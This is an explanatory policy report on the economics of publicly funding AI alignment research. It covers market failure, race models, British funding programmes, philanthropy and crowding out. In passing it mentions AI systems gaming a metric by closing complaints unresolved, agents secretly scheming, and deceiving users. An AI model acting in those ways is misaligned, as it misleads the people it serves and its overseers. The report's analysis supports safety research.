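# Public funding of alignment research when AI developers compete on capability

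## Why governments pay for alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. For example, if an office tells a poorly aligned system to reduce its number of open customer complaints, the system may mark complaints closed without settling them. Governments fund some of this research, while private developers spend far more on making their systems more capable. The case for public funding draws on an economic argument from around 1960 about research that benefits people who did not pay for it, and on a more recent argument about companies that skimp on safety to stay ahead of each other.

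Three other terms come up often. Capability is how much an AI system can do. A system that can plan a family's move, hire the van and change the address at the bank is more capable than one that can only draft the letter to the landlord. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable current AI systems, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The safety tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. A company that holds back a finished product for two months of testing loses sales, and perhaps its lead over a competitor.

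### Why companies underinvest in safety knowledge

A company pays for research until another dollar of it stops bringing in a dollar of profit. For society, more research is worthwhile as long as the benefits to everybody exceed the cost. Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, explained in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) why companies stop well short of that point in basic research. Its results turn up in unexpected fields, so a firm with a narrow range of products can use little of what it discovers, and other firms often can use the rest. Economists use the term "spillover" for a benefit to firms or countries that did not pay for the research. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) concludes that policies that lower a firm's research costs can leave society better off.

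The firm could sell its findings to everyone who benefits, but *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) showed why such a market works badly. Buyers cannot judge information before they have it, and once they have it they no longer need to pay. Any buyer can also copy it at almost no cost and compete with the seller. Patents help only partly, because using an idea reveals some of it and employees take what they know to their next job. Arrow therefore expected private enterprise to underinvest in research, especially basic research, which is used mainly as an input to other research. He concluded that a government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, would have to finance part of it.

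Alignment research fits this description fairly well. If one developer spends years on a method for detecting when a system is misleading its users, its rivals can read the paper or hire the person who wrote it.

Accidents are a separate reason for governments to pay, and would be one even if a company could keep every result secret. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that unsafe development of very powerful AI endangers society as well as the developers. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage, including $50 million to the company, and $5 million of research would cut the chance of the accident by two percentage points. The research would save society $20 million on average, but the company would save only $1 million, which is less than the research costs,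 so it would not do the research.

The difference between spillovers and externalities matters when designing a subsidy. A grant can supply missing knowledge, but a developer deciding whether to apply it still weighs the safety tax against its own $50 million and ignores the other $950 million.

These arguments do not show how large a subsidy should be. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Academies' study of public support for computing research, reviewed serious theoretical objections to research subsidies and kept the general presumption in their favour. But in *Can the Nelson-Arrow Paradigm Still Be the Beacon of Innovation Policy?*, Trajtenberg (2012) conceded that economists had a very limited basis for saying how much underinvestment there is. He also noted that the reasoning assumes a closed economy, where knowledge does not leak abroad. He warned that a large benefit to society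 does not by itself justify a subsidy, since firms may do enough research unaided where private returns are also high, and that public money should therefore go to work with high social and low private returns. That warning applies with some force to alignment research, since a system that does what its users intend is also easier to sell.

Nelson later grew dissatisfied with the argument. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) wrote that he and Arrow had analyzed research mainly in terms of market failure, and that the failure of markets at a task explains little about the universities and public laboratories that take it on. He did not retract his 1959 point that basic research generally belongs in those institutions because they are much more used to publishing what they find. Publication is close to a condition for public funding, because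 if the results stay inside one company, most of the spillovers that justified the subsidy never happen.

### Where AI safety stops being a public good

A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be stopped from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI safety, meaning measures against accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, which is a wider field than alignment research. It argues that a new technique for inspecting the inner workings of an AI system may stay private for a while but eventually influences practice across the field, where open publication is common. Each company and country can then wait for others to pay, and total investment falls short.

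Safety research is only partly a public good. The computing power, money and specialist researchers it needs are private goods, since a researcher who spends the week on one laboratory's problem is not available for another's. Governments may also keep safety tools to themselves to preserve a technological lead, even where sharing them would make everyone safer. The most serious problem for a funder of alignment research is that safety work and capability work overlap. Blomquist and colleagues think that some safety work, such as monitoring tools, incident-response protocols and shutdown mechanisms, separates cleanly from capability work, but that technical alignment research is tightly coupled with advances in capability. A publicly funded result may therefore also help every rival who reads it build a more capable system.

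Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that the label could do harm. Companies that expect to pay for research alone but share whatever they discover may invest less, and talk of collective responsibility may reduce pressure on the few developers who could do most. They base this largely on analogies with climate and health policy and do not measure how companies respond, so it is only a risk to watch for.

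They also distinguish between two kinds of public goods, which matters for subsidies. For some, a single success is enough because everyone can use the breakthrough. For others, protection depends on the weakest participant, as when a disease spreads from the one country that does not monitor it. Alignment research is mostly of the first kind. Safe use of AI looks much more like disease control, because a published method protects nobody from a developer who leaves it out to save time.

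### How a race erodes safety

A race is a competition in which the advantage of arriving first or being ahead leads developers to accept more risk than they would alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016), and Bova and colleagues later extended it.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Bova and colleagues interpret *c* as the speed at which a team could develop the AI if it took no precautions, so *s* is a safety tax, the amount of speed a team gives up to take precautions. The probability of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The AI works as it should with probability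 *s*, and there is a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium to find out how much safety the teams choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, at which no participant can do better by changing only its own. It can leave all of them worse off than another set of choices that they could reach only by changing together.

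For example, suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both begin at full safety, so each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and since a win is worth almost 1, it gains about 0.01. The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team gains overall, so it makes the cut. The other team does the same, and both keep cutting. As safety falls, winning loses value because more wins end in disaster. At *s* = 0.5, the gain and loss from a further cut are both 0.005, so the teams stop there, with a 50% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed at full safety.

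More generally, a team that makes a small cut in safety gains *se*/μ and loses 1/*n* for each unit of safety given up. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*) when μ is smaller than *en*, and zero otherwise. In the example, having five teams instead of two raises the risk to 80%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60% with five teams and to zero with two.

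Armstrong and colleagues also find that information increases the risk. In their two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once each team learns its own capability. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

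These results depend on assumptions, including a single prize, equal enmity between all teams and a disaster that wipes out the prize's value for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues showed, without observing any companies, that competition *can* push safety below the level the competitors themselves would prefer. That is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it isn't evidence that today's frontier developers are in such a race. The model also contains no public funder. It sets each team's capability by chance, so a team cannot respond to an improvement in safety by building something more powerful, which is a large omission when judging a subsidy.

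### Four possible results of a subsidy

Suppose that the risk of a serious accident stands at 10%, and that a government pays for alignment research which would bring it down to 6% if developers changed nothing else they do. (The figures are invented.) There are four possible outcomes:

- Risk falls fully, to 6%. Developers adopt the new methods and keep their plans for capability and release dates as they were.
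- Risk falls partly, to 8% for example, because developers use some of the added safety as room to release sooner or to drop precautions of their own.
- Nothing changes. Developers may have traded the whole gain for speed, or ignored the results, or the government may have paid for research that companies would have done anyway.
- Risk rises above 10%, because the new methods persuade developers to build or release systems that they would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

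Which of these outcomes public funding of alignment research produces depends in large part on risk compensation, in which developers build more capable systems or deploy sooner because safety has improved. Arrow described a related effect in 1962, when he observed that fire insurance weakens the motive to prevent fires.

A subsidy that lowers risk can still reduce welfare, the total value to society after counting the benefits of AI, the expected harm and the cost of public money. Arrow's formal rule was to continue public research spending until the expected social benefit of a little more equals what the same resources would bring elsewhere, though he thought the calculation tenuous in practice. In the basic race model, delay carries no penalty and nobody pays taxes, so lower risk always means a higher payoff if the number of teams and their enmity are fixed. Bova and colleagues had to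 consider risk and welfare separately. They study a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge reduces the incentive to cut corners by making winning less attractive, but it also costs the winner money. It can therefore raise safety and still leave firms worse off, though Bova and colleagues often find versions that improve both safety and firms' payoffs.

Hypothetical figures show that a subsidy's effect on risk can differ from its effect on social welfare. If an accident would do $1 billion of damage, a $50 million subsidy that cuts the risk from 10% to 8% prevents $20 million of expected harm and leaves society $30 million worse off. If the same subsidy instead leads developers to release a useful system earlier, bringing $100 million of benefits but raising the risk to 11%, expected harm rises by $10 million and society is still $40 million better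 off. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage, however, each percentage point of risk adds $10 billion of expected harm. That is far more than the subsidy or the early benefits, so whether society gains depends almost entirely on whether the risk falls. People who disagree about how bad an AI accident could be will therefore often disagree about a subsidy even when they agree on how it affects the risk.

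## What public funders and developers spend now

Before adding money to alignment research, a government needs to know how much the field already receives, who pays and when the funding ends. Headline totals are not enough, because some cover one year and others several, some include private gifts, and many include spending on other safety work. Britain is a useful case because its government has run a fund specifically for alignment research and also pays for larger programmes whose alignment share is hard to establish.

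### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, listed two priority questions. The first was how to stop an AI system from taking dangerous actions even when it tries to, for example with software that blocks payments until a person approves them. The second was how to design systems that do not attempt such actions, which is alignment research in the stricter sense.

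Universities, non-profits and companies could apply, usually for £50,000 to £1 million per project. The coalition also offered cloud computing time from Amazon Web Services, and private investment for ideas with commercial promise.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its report *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won funding, or about one application in thirteen. By the time AISI announced them in February 2026, new partners had added £12 million and the total had reached £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

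The projects vary widely. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying, among other things, when an AI system should remember or forget what it has learned about a user. A Stanford team is working on a training method with more predictable results, and will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, the public will have paid for gains in both capability and safety, the overlap that Blomquist and colleagues warned about.

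OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of the February increase. AISI gave no figures for the other private partners, which include Anthropic, Microsoft, AWS and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Public money therefore makes up at most four-fifths of the total and possibly much less, and some of it comes from Canada and Australia.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) promised in February that applications for another round would open that summer, and the UK government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, repeated the promise. By August, AISI had written on the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

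AISI gave no reason there. In the meantime, part of the team that had run the fund left to start Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research. Resolution's launch announcement lists AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, among the founders. The timing suggests that the departures may be connected to what happened with the second round, but this is a guess, since the announcement does not mention that round.

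The £27 million is a single payment, not an annual budget, which matters when drawing up a baseline. If the projects ran for two years on average (an invented figure), this source would give alignment research £13.5 million a year for two years and then nothing. A new £10 million annual grant would look like a small supplement in the first two years and a replacement for most of the lost money in the third.

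### Larger budgets with an unknown alignment share

AISI's own budget is bigger and more regular. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), set aside £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough by its account to maintain current operations. DSIT did not say how much of this would go to alignment research. AISI also does other work, such as testing whether AI systems could help people carry out cyberattacks, which is not alignment research because a system that helps with an attack at its user's request is doing what the user intended. A tenth of the £60 million would provide £6 million a year for alignment research, and two-fifths would provide £24 million. DSIT also did not say whether the institute's contribution to the Alignment Project comes out of this budget, so adding the two totals may count some money twice.

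On 24 October 2026, the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new AI systems, carry out research and develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not say over how many years. Spread evenly over three years, the money would raise AISI's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

None of the sums in the plan is specifically for alignment research, though some of AISI's £120 million may still go to it, since research is one of its stated purposes. The other security items are £165 million for biological threats, £60 million for cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in computer systems. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, lists the items in the final package, worth more than £700 million, and none is for alignment. The Budget added £40 million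 for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), but that unit's work begins after an AI system has misbehaved.

Later figures may also be harder to find. The UK government announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* that responsibility for AISI will move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, so the institute may no longer appear in DSIT's plans.

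A third British programme, Safeguarded AI, raises the separate problem of deciding what counts as alignment funding. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another government funder, is spending £59 million on it. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, published by the news site Transformer when the Alignment Project began, noted that ARIA's programme was far larger. Safeguarded AI's researchers are developing ways to describe a system's surroundings mathematically, specify what the system must never do there, and prove that it will not do it. In a power network, the rule might be that no cable carries more than its rated load. A computer can check such a proof quickly, but the proof holds only as far as the mathematical description matches the real network.

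Most of the teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* are at universities, including Oxford, Edinburgh and University College London. Proving that an AI system will stay within set limits is fairly close to alignment research. But ARIA now describes the programme's aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer-controlled systems, and its open call for proposals concerns cybersecurity. Using AI to find flaws in a hospital's software is valuable, but it does little to make the AI itself do what people intend. We would need to go through the projects one by one to work out how much of the £59 million belongs in the baseline.

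AISI also runs smaller grant schemes. Its Challenge Fund has £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and pays up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as AI misuse and attempts to get around safeguards. On its *Grants* page, AISI asks applicants to propose research that would not otherwise happen, a condition that is hard to check. An earlier scheme funded 20 projects on protecting society from AI failures, for example in financial markets and energy grids.

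| British programme | Amount | Period | Recipients | Private money | For alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | One round, launched July 2025, winners announced February 2026 | 60 projects in 8 countries | £5.6 million from OpenAI, other shares unpublished | Nearly all |
| AISI budget | £66 million, then £60 million a year | 2025/26, then to 2029/30 | AISI | None listed | Share unpublished |
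| Addition to AISI budget | £120 million | Announced October 2026, years not given | AISI | None listed | Share unpublished |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Announced 2024 | Mostly university teams | None listed | Depends on the definition |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | Opened March 2025 | Universities and non-profits | None listed | Share unpublished |

In this table, the Alignment Project, one year of AISI's budget, Safeguarded AI and the Challenge Fund total £157 million. Only £27 million of that is clearly for alignment research, and private donors gave part of that £27 million. The table covers only Britain. A worldwide figure for public money would require sorting the programmes of the United States, Canada and the European Union in the same way. Announcements alone would not be enough, because a call for funding does not show how much was budgeted. Transformer noted, for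 example, that the White House called for similar funding a week before the Alignment Project began.

### A philanthropic grant larger than the public fund

Private donors have changed baseline funding more quickly than governments have. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical work on alignment and AI oversight in 2024. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder. The Alignment Project's initial £15 million ($20 million) was more than that estimate.

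Two years later the order had reversed. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million (about £120 million) to Resolution, a non-profit that former AISI staff had helped to start the month before. That is more than four times the funding for the whole Alignment Project. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

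Resolution explained in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million of the grant is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. A careful baseline would list the $108 million as committed and the rest as possible. Resolution did not say how long the money should last, but if it were spent over three years, the base alone would come to $36 million a year, about as much as the Alignment Project awarded in its only round. The base includes a small sum that Resolution will pass on to other researchers, which a funder should not count again when those researchers report their income.

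Coefficient Giving's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The Alignment Project's timetable allowed eight to ten weeks from the application deadline to a decision, but AISI announced the winners about five months after the deadline. The drawback of the faster process was less comparison, since Coefficient Giving chose one organisation while AISI compared more than 800 applications. Even so, a public funder should expect the private funding in its baseline to change while its own competition is still running.

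Some of the people Resolution hires already worked in the field. It wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and pays well above what universities and non-profits usually do. It concedes that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how much money the field can use, and that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. When a researcher leaves AISI for Resolution, private spending on alignment research rises, but the number of people doing it stays the same.

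Most grants are far smaller. Two Canadian professors and their team received $412,500 over two years from Coefficient Giving, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reported 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grant pays for software to detect AI agents that are secretly scheming, which is relevant to alignment, but others deal with biological threats.

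Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation, and donors who become rich when Anthropic goes public, could bring an enormous amount of new money into AI safety. Resolution has an interest in encouraging such gifts, and nobody knows yet how large they will be.

### Why developers' total investment is a poor comparison

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and computer chips (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is about $20,000 for every dollar the Alignment Project awarded, though this ratio is a poor measure of how neglected alignment research is.

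Much of the equipment has nothing to do with building more capable AI. Data centres also run web searches and store customers' files, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses. If the four companies doubled their investment to store more files, the ratio would double with no change in the danger from AI or in the research meant to reduce it. Some of the chips run safety experiments, so part of the $725 billion should count as safety spending. The list omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power from other companies. Capital expenditure excludes salaries, which are often the largest cost of theoretical research. It counts the full price of a data centre during construction, although the company will use it for years.

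It would be more useful to know how much developers spend on alignment research and how much they spend on research that raises capability, including salaries and computing power. A government needs the first figure to judge whether public money might replace private money, and the second to judge whether safety is keeping pace. Ordinary company accounts contain neither, because they report research and development as a single total. In the United States, companies whose shares are not publicly traded generally do not have to publish accounts at all.

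Staff numbers and shares of computing power could fill part of the gap where developers choose to disclose them, but both depend on how a company classifies its work. A developer with 20 people studying how AI systems deceive their users and 200 training its products to follow instructions could justifiably report either 20 or 220 alignment researchers. It could therefore raise its reported safety effort without changing anyone's work. Shares of computing power are just as ambiguous, since a training run that makes a system follow instructions better also makes it easier to sell.

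Developers' payments to outsiders are easier to see than their internal spending, but are a poor guide to it. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project could be a tenth of what it spends on internal alignment research, or a hundredth. Gifts in kind are even harder to value. According to EconoTimes's *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), OpenAI promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic promised it up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Together these pledges are worth up to £200 million, more than seven times the Alignment Project's funding, but none of this is cash or for alignment research, and credits may cost a developer much less to provide than a customer would pay for them.

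Resolution's founders argue that most safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Irving used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, so this judgement deserves some weight, though the founders are also arguing that donors should fund an alternative. If they are right, companies could spend a lot on safety research and still leave theoretical work short of money.

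The effect of a subsidy depends heavily on the missing figure for private spending. If developers together spent £50 million a year on alignment research, a public grant of £25 million a year would raise the total by half, provided they did not cut their own spending in response. If they spent £1 billion, the same grant would add 2.5%, and a cut of only 2.5% in their own spending would cancel it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS are already AISI's partners in the Alignment Project. AISI could ask them for their figures, using a common definition of alignment research, before it designs another round.

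## Checking that public money adds to private safety work

Even if developers disclosed their current spending on alignment research, a government would not know how much they would spend once it began funding some of the same work. Additionality is the research that exists only because of the subsidy. A developer may cut its own safety work because somebody else is now doing it, and this crowding out can reduce additionality to nothing. Public money may also raise the pay of researchers already in the field, which increases everyone's spending but produces little extra research.

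### When a developer cuts its own work

As an invented example, suppose a developer wants 100 units of safety work done before it releases a product and does not mind who does them. Without public funding, it pays for all 100. If the government pays for 30, the developer pays for only 70, so the government has saved the developer money without adding any research. The same is true of any public funding up to 100 units. A programme of 130 units therefore adds only 30, less than a quarter of what taxpayers paid for.

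The same thing can happen without a fixed target, when contributors are free to choose any amount. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models people who divide their income between private consumption and a public good. Each person cares how much of the public good there is, but not who pays for it. In equilibrium, a small transfer of income from one contributor to another leaves the total supply unchanged. Economists call this the neutrality result.

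Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short proof that also covers taxes. The total funding a contributor wants for a public good depends only on the sum of their own income and what everyone else gives. Suppose the government takes £10 in tax from a contributor and spends it on the public good. The contributor's income falls by £10, and the amount others give, now including the government, rises by £10. That sum is unchanged, so the contributor wants the same total as before and gives £10 less, which means public money has replaced private money pound for pound.

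Neutrality requires everyone who pays the tax to be a contributor already. It also fails, as Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, point out, once somebody's tax exceeds what that person was giving voluntarily. An alignment subsidy fails both conditions, because most taxpayers give nothing to alignment research. That doesn't rule out heavy crowding out, however. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* work out what happens when there is one contributor and other people pay part of the tax. For each pound the government spends, the contributor gives less by

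(*sa* + *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *s* is the share of the cost that the contributor pays in tax, *a* is how quickly the value of an extra pound to the contributor falls as the contributor gets richer, and *b* is how quickly the value of an extra unit of the public good falls as the supply grows. If the contributor pays the whole tax, *s* is 1 and the cut is a full pound. If it pays none of the tax and *a* equals *b*, the cut is 50p. If *a* is zero, as for the developer with the fixed target, the cut is a full pound whoever pays the tax.

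The notes are about households, but applied to profit-maximising companies they imply that public money would add little to private safety work. Such a company values its billionth pound about as much as its first, so *a* is close to zero and the predicted crowding out is nearly complete. A university laboratory that depends on each new grant to keep going has a high *a* and would cut much less of its own work.

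Public research is seldom a perfect substitute for a developer's own, though, so it displaces less private work. If the developer in the example can use only half of the 30 public units, it cuts its own work by 15 and the total rises to 115. Contributors may also value contributing for its own sake, which economists call a warm glow. Companies have comparable reasons to keep a safety team, such as protecting their reputation or having people who can understand and apply outside research.

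In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) tested whether compulsory contributions displace voluntary ones one for one. The subjects were 108 economics students who played for cash in groups of three. Each player had seven tokens to keep or put into a common fund, and the payoffs were set so that in equilibrium each player would contribute three. Other groups played the same game with a compulsory contribution of two tokens. Under full crowding out, these players would have cut their voluntary contributions by two tokens, leaving the total unchanged. Total contributions were instead 0.57 tokens per player higher, so about 71.5% of the compulsory contribution was crowded out. In the last round with each set of partners, when there was no future cooperation to protect, crowding out was 84%.

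Studies of real donations found much less crowding out. Andreoni cites estimates of about 5% and 28% for charities and 13% for public radio. A frontier developer's response is probably closer to the laboratory result, because the developer can watch what the government funds and adjust its budget, while most radio listeners don't know how large the station's public grant is. But we can't determine the figure for a company from experiments on students, and the developer may not regard a university's work as a substitute for its own at all.

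The effect also depends on how the government pays. In one of Andreoni and Bergstrom's models, the government refunds a fraction of each voluntary contribution and covers the cost with taxes that rise with total refunds. A higher refund rate always increases the supply of the public good if people want more of both the public good and private consumption as they grow richer. The refund makes the next unit cheaper for the contributor, whereas a block of publicly funded research does not. Suppose the developer would do 110 units instead of 100 if the government paid a fifth of the bill. The government would pay for 22 units and get 10 extra, which is better than paying for 30 and getting no extra. But it would have to check that the developer's 110 units really were safety work.

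### When the money goes into pay

Crowding out can happen even if no developer changes its budget. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists responds slowly to pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American wage data and found that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50% too high. Companies without government money also had to pay the higher wages, so some could afford less research.

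*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Postrel, 1999) describes data from 1968 to 1994 in which pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills defence projects needed, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers. This difference makes a general boom in engineering a less likely explanation for the pay rises.

A hypothetical field shows how much such a pay rise can reduce the extra research that public money buys. The field has 1,000 researchers paid £100,000 each, 600 employed by developers and 400 by public funders. Suppose the elasticity of supply is 0.5, so a 1% rise in pay brings in about 0.5% more researchers. The government adds £20 million, raising total spending by 20% to £120 million. Pay then rises by about 13%, but the number of researchers rises by only about 6%, to 1,063. Nearly £13 million of the £20 million goes on higher pay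 for the original 1,000 researchers. The government has spent about £320,000 for each researcher added to the field.

The split between employers is worse for private safety work. If developers keep spending £60 million, they can now afford only 531 researchers instead of 600. Their accounts show no crowding out, though they have lost more than a tenth of their safety staff. David, Hall and Toole's review of research subsidies, described below, distinguishes private spending from the amount of research it buys. A funder therefore needs to track how many safety researchers developers employ as well as how much they spend. The same applies to computing power if extra demand from publicly funded projects raises its price.

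We don't know how elastic the supply of alignment researchers is, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Resolution's well-paid posts add to the competition for experienced researchers that public institutes and universities already face from the developers. But the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications for 60 grants, so plenty of people are willing to do this work on a grant. Some of them may be mathematicians or computer scientists who could move into alignment without years of retraining. Applying doesn't prove that they would be good at it, but the supply of newcomers is probably more elastic than the supply of people who can lead a team.

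Whether public money adds to safety work also depends on who is hired. A public institute that hires from a developer's safety team adds nobody to the field if the developer leaves the post empty. Hiring somebody who was making AI systems more capable moves a researcher from capability work to alignment.

A funder can increase the supply of researchers directly, for example by paying for doctoral places or a year of retraining. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, drew attention to this choice, since ordinary research grants increase only demand. If the elasticity in the invented field were 2, the result would reverse, and the same £20 million would raise the number of researchers by about 13% and pay by about 6%. Training takes time, so an alignment fund that grows over five years is less likely than a sudden increase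 to end up paying the same people more. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, looked back at the strain on the market for researchers when the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, doubled between 1998 and 2003.

### What studies of research subsidies have found

Economists have studied for decades whether public funding of ordinary research and development (R&D) displaces private funding, an effect called crowding out. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed about thirty studies covering 35 years. The careful studies tended to find that public money drew in private research, but the reviewers called the findings "ambivalent" overall and declined to average them. The studies covered different countries, industries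 and kinds of support, and few specified the policy change being evaluated. An average could also hide cases of severe crowding out, the cases a funder most needs to recognise.

Their account of how a company responds to a grant is more useful for alignment than the count of studies. A company lists its possible research projects from the most to the least profitable and works down the list until the next project would earn less than the money for it costs. What a grant does depends on how the company raises money:

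- A company that cannot raise any more money spends the whole grant on extra research.
- A company that can borrow, but at a rising cost, uses the grant partly to replace its own money, so research rises by less than the grant.
- A company that can raise as much as it likes at the same cost does more research only if the grant makes investors trust it more and so lowers that cost.

The largest developers are close to the last case. A typical Alignment Project award of £450,000 gives their investors no new information, so a grant for work a developer already planned would mostly save it money. David and colleagues also explain why a government may choose such projects. Officials want a high success rate, and the projects most likely to succeed are often those with a good commercial return. In alignment, these could be methods that make a system follow instructions better.

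Public funding can also encourage private research. If a university develops a new way to detect deception in AI models, a developer can test it on its own systems, and a publicly funded computing cluster spares a small company a large fixed cost. Both raise the return on further private research. But a company may give up on a problem if it expects a subsidised rival to solve it first.

Good applicants win more grants and would outperform other applicants even without them, which makes the effect of a grant hard to measure. Newer studies handle this problem better. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used a regression discontinuity design to compare small companies that the US Department of Energy had ranked for research grants between 1995 and 2013. Companies just above the funding line are much like those just below it, except that they get the money, so a sudden jump in later results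 at the line is probably due to the grant. A first-stage grant was about $150,000 in the later years.

*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. Patents and revenue also rose. The effects were stronger for companies that were short of finance, and Howell found little evidence that investors treated the award as a mark of quality. She reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that a larger second-stage grant had almost no effect beyond a small rise in patenting. Almost 40% of the first-stage winners had not applied for the second-stage grant.

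These results apply fairly well to a new alignment non-profit or a three-person company that cannot pay for its first experiments. They are weak evidence about a developer with billions to invest, because the small grants worked by easing a shortage of money that such a developer doesn't have. The weak effect of the second-stage grants also suggests that a bigger grant to the same recipient may not have a proportionally bigger effect.

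Medical research is a better comparison for grants to universities. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) used quirks in the NIH's reviewing rules that gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. They traced grants to company patents that built on the research, and found that an extra $10 million of public funding led to a net increase of 2.3 private patents. Developers could build on alignment research in the same way, since the results are usually public. But a drug company patents a discovery because it hopes to sell a drug, while a new safety method may raise a developer's safety tax and bring it little benefit. Patents would also be a poor measure in alignment, where researchers mostly publish papers and code.

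Defence research gives the most encouraging figures. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied the sharp rise in defence research in rich countries after 2001. In their 2019 paper, they found that 10% more public defence R&D led to 4.3% more private R&D, according to a summary by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2019). ITIF calculated that American defence research had therefore drawn in about as much private money as the government spent. ITIF (2021) gave a lower estimate of 52 cents of extra private research per public dollar, based on a 2020 version of the paper with 23 years of data. Either figure would be excellent for an alignment fund. However, a company that wins a defence research contract has a reason to invest its own money because it can hope to sell the finished aircraft to the government, whereas a grant for alignment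 research usually comes with no later order.

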